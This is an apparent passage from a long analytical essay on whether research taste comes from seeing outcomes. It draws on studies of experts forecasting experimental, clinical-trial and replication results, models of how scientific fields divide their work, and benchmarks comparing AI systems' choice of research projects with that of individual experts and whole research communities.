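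In the logarithmic curve for accuracy, the constant *a* is the learner's head start. Comparing how many outcomes two learners have learned from predicts the gap in their accuracy only if *a* is the same for both, and it often is not. The larger of Tong and colleagues' two models was 11.6 points more accurate than the smaller one before either had trained on any pairs of papers.

Much of a scientist's head start also comes from other people's outcomes in compressed form. A lecturer who tells students never to trust a yield from an uncalibrated instrument may be passing on the lesson of hundreds of misleading reactions in one sentence. No survey of reading or supervision would count those reactions.

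## Whether experienced scientists predict results better

If scientists develop research taste by seeing outcomes, those who have seen more should be better at predicting results. Researchers have tested this by asking junior and senior scientists to forecast the results of the same studies. In most of these tests, experience made little or no difference to accuracy, although forecasting a study's results is a narrower task than choosing a project.

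### Forecasts of a button-pressing experiment

DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academics to forecast the results of an experiment in which nearly 10,000 online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair. Each worker saw one of 18 versions of the instructions, which differed only in one paragraph about motivation. For example, some workers earned a bonus for every 100 points, while others raised money for charity. About 550 people worked under each version, so the average scores were precise.

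The 208 academics who gave complete forecasts were mostly economists and psychologists. They saw the average scores for three versions and predicted the other 15. Their average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual scores and was off by about 5% of a typical score. Individual academics' errors were 81% larger on average, and 96% of them were less accurate than the average forecast.

Associate and full professors made somewhat larger errors than assistant professors, and the least-cited academics were the most accurate. Forecasts were no better from academics who worked in a particular field, had used the same online workforce, or had written a paper on the motive in question. The estimate for having written such a paper was precise enough to rule out even a 5% reduction in error. The academics had expected the most-cited among them to do better and doctoral students to do worse.

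DellaVigna and Pope gave the same task to students and to online workers who had not taken part in the experiment. They then fitted a model with two types of forecaster. Reliable forecasters had little bias, while unreliable ones guessed far too low and had more than twice as much random error.

| Group | Forecasters | Estimated share who were reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 208 | 89% |
| Doctoral students in economics | 147 | 84% |
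| Undergraduates | 158 | 76% |
| MBA students | 160 | 72% |
| Online workers | 762 | 32% |

The academics' advantage came from guessing the general level of the scores more accurately. Someone choosing between projects mainly needs to rank them correctly, and undergraduates, MBA students and online workers ranked the 15 versions about as well as the academics did. Doctoral students ranked them better.

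Pressing buttons is an artificial task, and the forecasters spent only minutes on it. DellaVigna and Pope suggest that experts might do better with more time to think, or on questions with more economic or institutional detail. But DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) found a similar pattern in a broader study, *Forecasting Social Science*, which analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field did not help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that behavioural scientists also overestimate how well their field's interventions work.

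### Cancer researchers and clinical trials

Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 experts and 58 trainees to forecast attempts to repeat published cancer experiments in mice. On average, the experts gave a 75% chance that a repeat would find a statistically significant effect again. Five of the six repeats had results by then, and none of those five had succeeded.

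The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecast of 75% for an experiment that then fails scores 0.56. The experts averaged 0.55 when forecasting statistical significance.

Experts with a higher h-index, a measure that combines numbers of papers and citations, were somewhat more accurate. Experts did slightly worse on studies close to their own work, scoring 0.61 compared with 0.52 on other studies (lower is better). But all five repeats failed, so the most accurate forecasters were the most pessimistic. If all five had succeeded, the specialists' optimism would have made them more accurate. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether experience helps people tell good experiments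 from bad ones.

Clinical trials give a more balanced test because some succeed. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) surveyed the scientists in charge of newly registered trials, who each forecast three things about their own trial.

| Event | Trials with known outcomes | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score |
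|---|---|---|---|---|
| A positive main result | 104 | 60% | 43% | 0.25 |
| Recruiting the planned number of patients | 281 | 79% | 43% | 0.38 |
| Finishing on time | 536 | 72% | 13% | 0.52 |

The investigators predicted their trials' main results no better than someone who always said 50%. But when one trial had a positive result and another did not, the investigator in charge of the positive one had given the higher forecast about three times out of four. Like the online workers in the button-pressing experiment, the investigators were better at ranking outcomes than at giving accurate absolute forecasts. Only one in six of those invited replied. The researchers offered no reward for accuracy, so some may have given the forecast they thought an investigator ought to give.

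### Markets that anticipated replications

Groups of researchers have done better at predicting which published findings will hold up when someone repeats the study. Many of these forecasts come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a replication succeeds, so the price reflects their combined estimate of the chance of success. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the markets for 103 replications and found that they predicted the result correctly 73% of the time. Average survey answers correlated with the results about as closely as market prices did.

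Recent results are mixed. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes a programme across many social and behavioural sciences in which about half of 164 papers replicated. Two methods of combining human predictions were right 76% and 78% of the time on their best measures. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found a weaker relationship for classic psychology experiments. Outcomes had a correlation of 0.43 with market prices and 0.26 with survey answers, and the survey correlation was compatible with no relationship.

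These forecasts are averages across a group, and an average can be accurate even when few of the individual forecasts are. In the button-pressing experiment, averaging five academics' forecasts cut the error by about a third compared with using a single academic's. People forecasting replications can also see how strong the original evidence was, an advantage that a scientist starting a new project lacks. Gordon and colleagues found that the original study's *p*-value, a measure of how surprising its data would be if there were no effect, was related to whether the study replicated.

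*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) compared 98 people experienced in evaluating research with 88 beginners. Working in groups, they estimated whether each claim would replicate, discussed it and revised their estimates. Replications later tested 29 of the claims. The experienced participants classified 61% correctly and the beginners 69%, but experienced participants and beginners scored almost equally on a measure that accounted for confidence. Since 19 of the 29 claims replicated, someone who predicted that every claim would replicate would have been right 66% of the time.

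The same paper describes an earlier project in which the task was more like choosing a new study. Experts predicted the results of 22 tests of whether established theories would hold in a new setting. Both the market and the survey were right only half the time.

### Why experience might not show

Perhaps scientists learn very little from each outcome. The forecasts of trial deadlines fit this explanation. It is easy to tell whether a trial finished on time, and an investigator who has run several trials has probably seen most of them run late. Yet the investigators put the chance of finishing on time at 72%, but only 13% of the trials did. Investigators may treat each delay as bad luck, as surgeons seem to do with their own failures.

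DellaVigna and Pope thought that more practice with feedback could improve forecasts considerably. Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, tested a short version of this. They randomly assigned 148 cancer experts to a control group or a training group, which forecast five recently completed trials and learned how accurate its forecasts were. Both groups then forecast trials that were still running. The training group's Brier score was 0.21 and the control group's was 0.22, and chance could easily explain the difference. Both groups did better than someone who always said 50%.

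Another explanation is that most of the benefit comes from the first few outcomes a scientist learns. Suppose that people's accuracy, like that of Tong and colleagues' models, rises with the logarithm of the number of outcomes, gaining *b* for each tenfold increase. A professor who has seen 40 outcomes would then be 0.6*b* more accurate than a junior colleague who has seen ten. If old outcomes also lose 10% of their value every year, a scientist with thirty years' experience would be only 0.17*b* more accurate than one with ten. Five more outcomes add about 0.05*b* for someone who has already seen 40, so the cancer experts' training was probably too short to show an effect even if they learned from it. A weak link between seniority and accuracy is therefore compatible with the data-volume argument, which depends only on accuracy continuing to rise over the much larger numbers of outcomes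 available to an AI.

Doctoral students did about as well as professors, which also suggests that learning levels off. But economics departments select their students, who may have been good forecasters before they arrived. DellaVigna and Pope cite research in which school teachers improved steadily over their first few years. Later gains do not seem to be large, even with better feedback. Surgeons learn how an operation went within days or weeks, and *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* compares how well consultants and trainees predict which patients will have complications or die. Consultants usually predicted better, but often only slightly, and in one study the trainees did better.

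Predicting single results may also be a different skill from choosing projects. A chemist may be unable to say which of two similar catalysts will work but still be good at noticing that a neglected problem has become solvable. In forecasting studies, people answer questions that someone else has chosen, while a scientist has to think of the questions. Even the investigators who forecast their own trials had already rejected their weaker ideas, and the survey could not show how those would have turned out.

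If scientists became much better at choosing projects without becoming better at forecasting, their later papers should have more impact. Sinatra and colleagues found no clear sign of this in the long careers they examined, though they could have missed modest gains.

#### How to tell the explanations apart

Comparing junior and senior scientists at one point in time cannot separate these explanations, because the groups differ in more than the number of outcomes they have seen. Many people leave science early, and those who stay may have been better from the start. That should make experience look more useful than it is, which makes the lack of a clear advantage more surprising. But senior scientists may know less about recent methods.

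A better test would follow the same people over time. Researchers could randomly assign new doctoral students to forecast 20 or 200 experiments in their field, give them prompt results and an explanation of each failure, and compare them with students who got no practice. The competing explanations predict different results for this test.

| Explanation | After 20 outcomes | After 200 outcomes | Later choice of projects |
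|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists learn little from each outcome | Forecasts barely improve | Forecasts improve clearly | Improves slowly, along with forecasts |
| Learning levels off early | Forecasts improve clearly | Little further gain | Improves early, then levels off |
| Forecasting and choosing are different skills | Forecasts may improve | Forecasts may improve further | Does not improve |

The last column is the hardest to measure. The students would have to rank their own project ideas, and a funder would have to pay for a random sample of the low-ranked ones. Otherwise nobody would know whether the rejected ideas were worse. Since each project takes a year or more and its result depends partly on luck, the trial would need many students and several years.

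### How much taste varies between researchers

Some people forecast results better than others, but seniority does not predict who they are. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that people who were accurate about one study tended to be accurate about others. A panel of motivated people who forecast repeatedly was also more accurate, but repeat forecasters in general were not, so motivation or ability may explain the panel's success better than practice does.

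DellaVigna and Pope picked out the most promising fifth of the students using mainly one trial question, along with how long people took and how confident they were. Individually, these students were 15% more accurate than the academics. The same method did not find a better group among the academics, who differed less from one another. A few past forecasts may therefore be a better guide to someone's judgment than a long list of publications, at least early in their career.

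Forecasting accuracy does not measure how much more a scientist with better taste would discover. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, needs an estimate of this for its model of how quickly AI could speed up AI research. The model assumes that each standard deviation of ability multiplies the value of a researcher's choices by roughly the same factor. In the model, the choices of someone three standard deviations above the median, or about one researcher in 700, are worth about 3.7 times the median researcher's, which works out to a factor of about 1.55 per standard deviation.

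The group checked the shape of this curve against a survey of 12 people. It compared the increase in taste per standard deviation between a 90th-percentile researcher and a top researcher with the increase between the median researcher and a top one. If each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, the ratio of the two should be 1. The median ratio was 1.01 if respondents had a population of 1,000 researchers in mind, and 0.95 if they had 100 in mind. Twelve people's impressions are weak evidence about the curve's shape, and even weaker evidence about whether it continues beyond the best human researchers, where the model also applies it up to a limit.

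The gap is similar in size when measured by citations. In Sinatra and colleagues' model of physicists' careers, the personal factor *Q* has a variance of 0.21 on a natural-log scale. For a project of the same potential, a physicist one standard deviation above the median therefore gets about 1.6 times as many citations as the median physicist, and one three standard deviations above gets about four times as many. The agreement with 3.7 may be a coincidence, because *Q* does not measure taste alone. Even if both figures are right, a laboratory could gain more from its best judge than they imply, because that person may choose what everyone else works on.

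## One researcher, one laboratory or a whole field as the baseline

In DellaVigna and Pope's button-pressing experiment, the academics' average forecast was more accurate than the forecasts of 96% of the individual academics. An AI system that matched a typical academic would therefore have been less accurate than the group's average. Whether AI has seen more research outcomes than people, or judges research better, similarly depends on the baseline, which is usually one researcher's career, one laboratory or a whole field.

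| Baseline | Question it answers | Projects in thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| One career | Can an AI replace one person's judgment? | 40 |
| One laboratory | Can an AI steer an organisation's research? | About 130 |
| A field of 1,000 scientists | Can an AI choose better than science as it now runs? | About 20,000 |

The middle estimate for a typical scientist is 40 outcomes of their own. The laboratory has six researchers who each finish 0.7 projects a year. The thousand scientists have 40,000 such outcomes between them, but if two people share each choice, these come from 20,000 different projects.

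### One career

Individuals make most decisions about what to work on, and they can use only what they remember or can look up in time. If another laboratory tried the chemist's catalyst ten years ago and the chemist never heard about it, that outcome can't inform the decision. On this view, human memory is the real limit, and it doesn't matter that other people produced the outcomes an AI learns from. A student who can ask either a senior colleague or an AI which project to start needs a comparison between the AI and one researcher.

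A scientist's experience overlaps with that of the rest of the field, since about half of the typical scientist's weighted total of 82 outcomes comes from other people's projects. Adding up the experience of everyone in a field therefore counts the same projects repeatedly. A typical scientist sees about 650 outcomes of all kinds before any weighting, so a thousand scientists see 650,000. If they followed only their own field, each of its 20,000 projects would be counted more than thirty times on average.

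### One laboratory

Oliver Sourbut, in a footnote to *You can't skip exploration*, suggests that the relevant rival to AI may be a research organisation, which can outlive any of its members. A laboratory also has equipment and unpublished failures. One member may be good at proposing experiments and another at interpreting them, so no single person needs all of the organisation's research taste.

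An AI could try to acquire that taste from the laboratory's research logs or from interviews with its staff. Sourbut argues that it would be competing with the experience of everyone in the organisation, which is larger than the logs, more tacit, and spread across many people. For example, the logs may show that the chemist gave up on a catalyst in March, while only the chemist and a former student remember that the furnace was faulty that month.

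Scattered experience also weakens the laboratory. Sourbut notes that people communicate taste and experience poorly, and that committees of experts sometimes outperform individuals but are slow. If the student has left, the remaining members may not know about the furnace. An AI with a good log might therefore outperform an organisation whose members have more experience but cannot combine it when making a decision.

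### A whole field

An AI trained on papers learns from a whole field's work, so comparing its count with one scientist's makes it look better than it should. Suppose the AI has read every paper from the field of 1,000 scientists. If half of the projects were published, it has seen 10,000 outcomes, which is 250 times one scientist's 40 but only half of the field's 20,000. Someone in the field already knew each outcome the AI has seen, and the field also knows the 10,000 that were never published.

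One objection to using a whole field as the baseline is that no scientist has ever drawn on all 20,000 outcomes to make a decision. The field therefore performs somewhere between its typical member and an imaginary scientist who remembers every outcome.

A field's goal is also unclear. Magnus (2007) argues that a group of people and tools can be described as thinking together, an idea called distributed cognition, only if one thinks of the group as performing a task. A laboratory's director can usually name its task, but chemists as a whole want cures, cheaper materials, prizes and an understanding of bonds, and they don't agree on how much each matters. Anyone who claims that an AI chooses better than chemists as a whole must therefore first specify the goal of chemistry.

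### How a field divides its work

A field can use scattered experience without pooling it, because scientists who disagree try different things. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, considers what happens when they all agree. His chemists want to find the structure of an important molecule, either by X-ray photography or by guessing and building models. They all correctly believe that X-rays have the better chance, so they all use X-rays. In Kitcher's story only model-building would have worked, so the chemists have not found the structure.

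He describes a method's chance of success with *n* people working on it as *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)). Here *p* is the chance with unlimited workers and *k* is how quickly extra effort pays off. Each new worker adds less than the one before, so at some point the next person is more useful on the weaker method. If *N* scientists choose between two methods that cannot both succeed, the best number for the stronger method is

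*n* = *N*/2 + ln(*p*₁/*p*₂)/(2*k*)

Suppose there are 100 chemists, *p* is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for models, and *k* is 0.05.

| How the chemists choose | On X-rays | On models | Chance that someone finds the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the better method | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| The best division | 57 | 43 | 83% |
| Everyone wants the prize | 72 | 28 | 81% |

In the last row, the chemists care only about winning a prize, and each person on the successful method is equally likely to win it. Chemists then move to the less crowded method until nobody gains by switching. This brings them close to the best division between the methods, although none of them intends it.

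Kitcher concedes that the assumption is an idealisation, since scientists do not know such odds precisely. Prizes can also fail when a method needs a minimum number of people before it has much chance. Nobody gains by being the first to switch, so a large community can get stuck on one method. Kitcher's remedy is for whole laboratories to switch together, which happens when a director can take the students along.

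An AI could therefore have better taste than every chemist and still do worse than the field as a whole, if everyone followed its first choice. But whoever runs thousands of copies of an AI can assign some of them to the weaker method. Kitcher imagines a "philosopher-monarch" with complete control over the scientific workforce and an unerring eye for the merits of theories. An AI company directing its own copies comes close to having that control, but no company can judge theories that reliably.

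### Can scientists share too much?

A field's disagreements can disappear when its members see the same evidence. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman describes four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment that everyone understands and a new one that is in fact better. Each works on whichever seems more promising, and work on the old treatment teaches nobody anything about the new one.

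At the start, only C and D think the new treatment is more likely than not to be better, so only they test it. Each gets a mildly unfavourable result, which occurs 40% of the time if the treatment is better and 60% if it is worse. Each result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds.

| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better | After seeing both results |
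|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 |

All four now prefer the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one again or discovers the mistake. This happens after a single round 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If D had seen only her own result, her belief would have fallen to 0.56 and she would have run another test.

Now suppose the researchers in the example share all their results and keep testing the new treatment for as long as they believe in it. They all stop testing once unfavourable results outnumber favourable ones by two. When 60% of results are favourable, the chance of ever falling *m* results behind is (0.4/0.6)^*m*. With *m* = 2, they abandon the better treatment 44% of the time.

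Now suppose C and D work separately. C gives up after falling one result behind, which happens 67% of the time, and D after falling two behind, which happens 44% of the time. Both give up only 30% of the time. Otherwise at least one of them eventually becomes almost certain that the treatment works and can convince the others by publishing all the results. The four researchers therefore end up with the better treatment 70% of the time if they share late and 56% of the time if they share immediately. Sharing late takes longer, and A and B keep working on the worse treatment while they wait.

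Zollman found the same trade-off in computer simulations of larger groups. Scientists who formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results settled on the better option more often than scientists who saw everyone's results, but took much longer. He also tried every possible network of up to six people. In four of the five most reliable six-person networks, removing any single link would have split the group in two.

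#### How far the result holds

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations under a wider range of conditions. In Zollman's version the old option succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, a difference that is very hard to detect. With ten scientists each running 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new option succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%.

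Adding scientists also left little reason to isolate them from one another. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better option in 99.12% of runs. The ring found it in every run but took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting communication helps only when learning is hard because there are few researchers, little data in each round, or options of nearly equal quality. Choosing projects can meet these conditions. A small specialty may have a dozen laboratories that each finish a few projects a year, and two research directions may differ only slightly. But Rosenstock and colleagues doubt that anyone can say which real communities fit the models. They also suggest better remedies than withholding good data, such as having some scientists keep testing the unpopular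 option or requiring more evidence before a field drops an idea.

The best-known historical example has not held up well either. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. According to the usual story, his study persuaded doctors to stop looking for a bacterial cause of stomach ulcers, which delayed its discovery by Robin Warren and Barry Marshall by thirty years. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's paper and found hardly any active work on the bacterial hypothesis, so his study could not have been what led researchers to drop it. They add that other examples are hard to find, partly because a widely read mistake also reaches more people who might notice it.

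If a field stays divided, scientists may go on testing a bad idea long after the evidence is clear. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that mechanisms that keep scientists trying different things can also stop them from agreeing quickly on a successful theory. Disagreement is useful when it lasts long enough to test the alternatives and then ends.

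### Copies of one model

Copies of an AI can share results far more completely than scientists can. In the earlier example of the hot-stove effect, about 67 of 100 chemists gave up a better method, which works 60% of the time, because each judged it only by their own results. If 100 copies each tried that method once and pooled the results before deciding, failures would outnumber successes only about 2% of the time.

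The copies would have to try it first, though. Zollman's four researchers had an average belief of 0.4975 in the new treatment, and C and D tested it only because they were more hopeful than the average. Four copies that all held the average belief would never have tested it.

Even different AI models seem to make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. By the clustering formula, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more models with the same correlation would never raise that above 1.3. A hundred people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 4.8 independent forecasters.

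The three models came from three companies, so copies of one model are probably even more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same underlying architecture, share more errors. It also found that more accurate models share more errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more alike as capability rises. Better models may therefore add less variety to a field than weaker ones.

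Voting does not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote often went against it. In research, an experiment can show which of the conflicting predictions was right, provided that someone is willing to run it against the majority's advice.

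A thousand copies of a model that run a thousand different experiments collect a thousand outcomes, and every copy can learn from all of them, even if the copies share errors in judgment. But those errors may lead the copies to choose similar experiments and misread the results in the same way. Their operator can reduce this risk by assigning some copies to experiments that the model rates poorly, or by using models with different training.

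### Comparing like with like

A fair comparison uses the same unit of outcome, the same discounts and the same decision for the AI and for the people.

The unit matters because an AI's total may be a number of runs, while a scientist's is a number of projects. An AI that learned from the logs of the language-processing team's 4,789 training jobs would still see only one outcome showing whether that project was worth doing.

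The discounts, like the choice of baseline, can greatly change an AI's apparent lead. In the scientist's total, a paper whose result the reader could have predicted counted as 0.03 of one of the scientist's own outcomes, so the papers the AI has read need a discount too. The table shows the lead of the AI that has read all 10,000 published projects, if accuracy grows by *b* for each tenfold increase in outcomes and the AI learns as efficiently as people do.

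| Comparison | AI's outcomes | People's outcomes | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers against one scientist's own projects, no discount | 10,000 | 40 | 2.4*b* |
| Papers at 0.03 each against one scientist's weighted total | 300 | 82 | 0.6*b* |
| Papers at 0.1 each against one scientist's weighted total | 1,000 | 82 | 1.1*b* |
| Papers at 0.03 each against a field that pooled everything | 300 | 20,000 | −1.8*b* |

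The third row may be the fairest comparison with a career. Papers got a low weight partly because people usually see the result before they try to predict it. A training program can hide the result until the model has made its prediction, and if it does, that part of the discount should not apply to the AI. Clustering affects both the scientist and the AI, but probably the AI more, because many of 10,000 papers from one field will share the same methods and mistakes. The last row is a limit that no real field reaches.

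The AI's decision also has to match the baseline. If the baseline is the chemist, the AI should choose among the same three candidate projects, with the same information and the same year's budget, before any result is in. Picking the more cited of two published papers is a different task. If the baseline is a laboratory, the AI should rank the experiments that the laboratory considered, including those it turned down. If the baseline is a field, the AI should divide a budget among many projects, because a field makes many choices.

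## How AI systems compare with each baseline so far

The best AI systems now choose machine-learning experiments more efficiently than individual experts. They are much worse at predicting which research proposals experts will prefer, and even thousands of AI agents propose little of what a research community later publishes. The results are mixed partly because some tests compare the AI with one expert and others with a whole field, and because the tests differ in what counts as a right answer.

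### Against individual experts

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given result. They wrote eight machine-learning tasks with no published solutions, on subjects such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The researcher, either an AI model or a human expert, described an experiment in words, received the result, and decided what to try next. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, which kept programming skill out of the comparison. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on one chip, or 120 hours overall.

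The 24 experts recruited for the comparison had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt became the baseline. A model that needs 10 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 20 hours of computing has a compute multiplier of 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary.

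The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks and the multipliers often differed enormously between them. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single figure. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. Their final scores, regardless of the computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months. Recent models have therefore become much faster at reaching an expert's result, but have improved far less at going beyond it.

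The tasks favoured quick learning, because scoring an attempt usually took less than ten minutes and had little noise. Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, so models had to invent their own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts did not attempt this version and would probably have done worse on it too.

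Neither the models nor the experts produced anything very new. None of the 540 AI submissions had a component missing from the published literature. Of the experts' submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a known part. The strongest human attempts handled noise better. Those experts first measured how much results varied from run to run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

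In one variant of the test, Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran. It often wrote down numerical predictions before the results arrived, as Nanda advises people to do. It became 1.38 times as efficient, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no improvement. Extra thought about the same outcomes may help, but the gain is modest.

#### Decisions in the middle of a project

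Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* examined sessions from early 2026 in which the company's staff worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. The researchers found 129 moments when the person took a detour before getting back on track. They showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

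This selection puts people at a disadvantage, because the researchers deliberately picked moments when the person had gone wrong. They also ran the test on 127 moments when the person's next step was strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. At those two rates, a model would beat the person half the time only if more than two-thirds of all decisions were detours, and the real share is probably much smaller. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so their outcomes are unknown, as are those of the untried options in any record with selective labels.

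Anthropic also had agents run a whole investigation into whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the ideal. A team of Claude agents, sharing results as they went, closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. The agents had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the humans, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

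#### Forecasts of research results

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* also compared its system, trained on 6,000 past pairs of ideas, with 25 researchers. They judged 45 pairs on language-processing topics they knew, with five people for each pair. Their majority vote picked the better idea in 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system did so in 29 (64.4%). Counting only the researcher who turned out to be best on each topic would have raised the human score to 27. The system beat the majority vote by seven pairs, so its lead could easily be larger or smaller in another sample.

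Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, gave management researchers short research pitches to sort into four tiers. The correct answer was the tier of the journal that published the paper, so guessing would score 25%. The 48 journal editors and board members averaged 36.2%, and their majority vote was right on 41.6% of the pitches with a clear winner. A small model trained on about 4,500 earlier papers scored 59.2%. The pitches left out methods and results, which editors normally see, so the test probably understates how well editors judge a full paper.

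The editors' career stage and confidence did not predict their accuracy, but the trained models' confidence did. Averaged over eight social sciences, the 10% of predictions with the highest model confidence were right 94.6% of the time. Doctoral students and postdocs were 40.8% accurate by majority vote, nearly the same as the editors, which fits the other evidence that seniority adds little to forecasting.

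Gong and colleagues cite BrainGPT, a language model trained further on the neuroscience literature, which surpassed neuroscientists at predicting experimental results on the BrainBench test.

### Against expert opinion

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept the pairs of proposals where one researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. They also limited how often each proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

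Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and every other model was within the range expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's accuracy is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general benchmarks for AI agents.

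The 77% measures how often researchers agree, not how often they are right. A model would lose marks for correctly predicting that a popular proposal would fail. Before the discussions and filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, so the benchmark covers the proposals on which people have a fairly stable opinion, and these may be a minority.

Fable 5 also did worse when both proposals in a pair answered the same question. It chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions and, by implication, in only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in answer to a question, and the researchers' instructions were not to focus on how well the proposal answered it. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs, so part of the gap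 with people may come from following the question too closely.

### Against a whole community

*IdeaTaste* compared groups of AI agents with entire research communities. The agents could search only the literature up to the end of 2025 in one of four areas of AI and computing, and they wrote proposals in groups of 300. The paper measured how closely these proposals matched the papers that people in the same area published in 2026. Because people don't all work on the same things either, it set the human level by comparing the 2026 papers with each other. The agents reached about 26% of that level on the literature they cited and 18% on their ideas.

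For two of the models, the researchers generated 3.8 to 17 times as many proposals, to equal the number of papers. The number of matches increased slowly and levelled off well below the human level. This would be expected if the proposals resemble each other, because the 5,000th would then add little to the first 300. Assigning each agent a topic spread the proposals out more but brought them only slightly closer to the papers.

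Matching published work is an imperfect test of taste because it rewards conventional choices and the published record leaves out abandoned projects. Llama 4 Scout, an older model, matched the most ideas but got the lowest ratings from human reviewers. People writing in 2026 could also read each other's new papers, which the agents could not. All six models were relatively small or cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Stronger models might do better, though the newer models matched fewer ideas than the older ones.

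A blind review tested whether the unusual proposals were good ideas that the community had overlooked. Eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers, all presented in the same format, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the papers averaged 71 for expected success and the proposals 50. Proposals that matched no human paper averaged 47. The papers scored only four points higher for presentation, so the agents wrote up their ideas nearly as well as people did. Nobody has carried out the proposals, so their ratings for expected success are only opinions.

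### Does the number of outcomes drive skill?

If the data-volume argument is right, models should improve as they train on more outcomes. Four studies trained models on labelled comparisons or decisions, each with a different label.

| Study | What the label records | Training examples | Accuracy before and after training | Accuracy on less familiar material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Which paper received more citations | 720,341 pairs | 58.1% to 77.3% (smaller model) | 80.9% on papers from the following year |
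| Gong and colleagues | Which tier of journal published the paper | 2,094 to 5,593 papers in each field | About 25% to between 55.0% and 85.5%, depending on the field | 37.9% in other fields |
| *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* | Which method scored higher on a leaderboard | About 10,600 pairs | 25.3% to 77.1% | 45.7% outside language processing |
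| *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* | Which method won on most benchmarks | 6,000 pairs | 51.9% to 77.0% | 63.6% on unpublished ideas |

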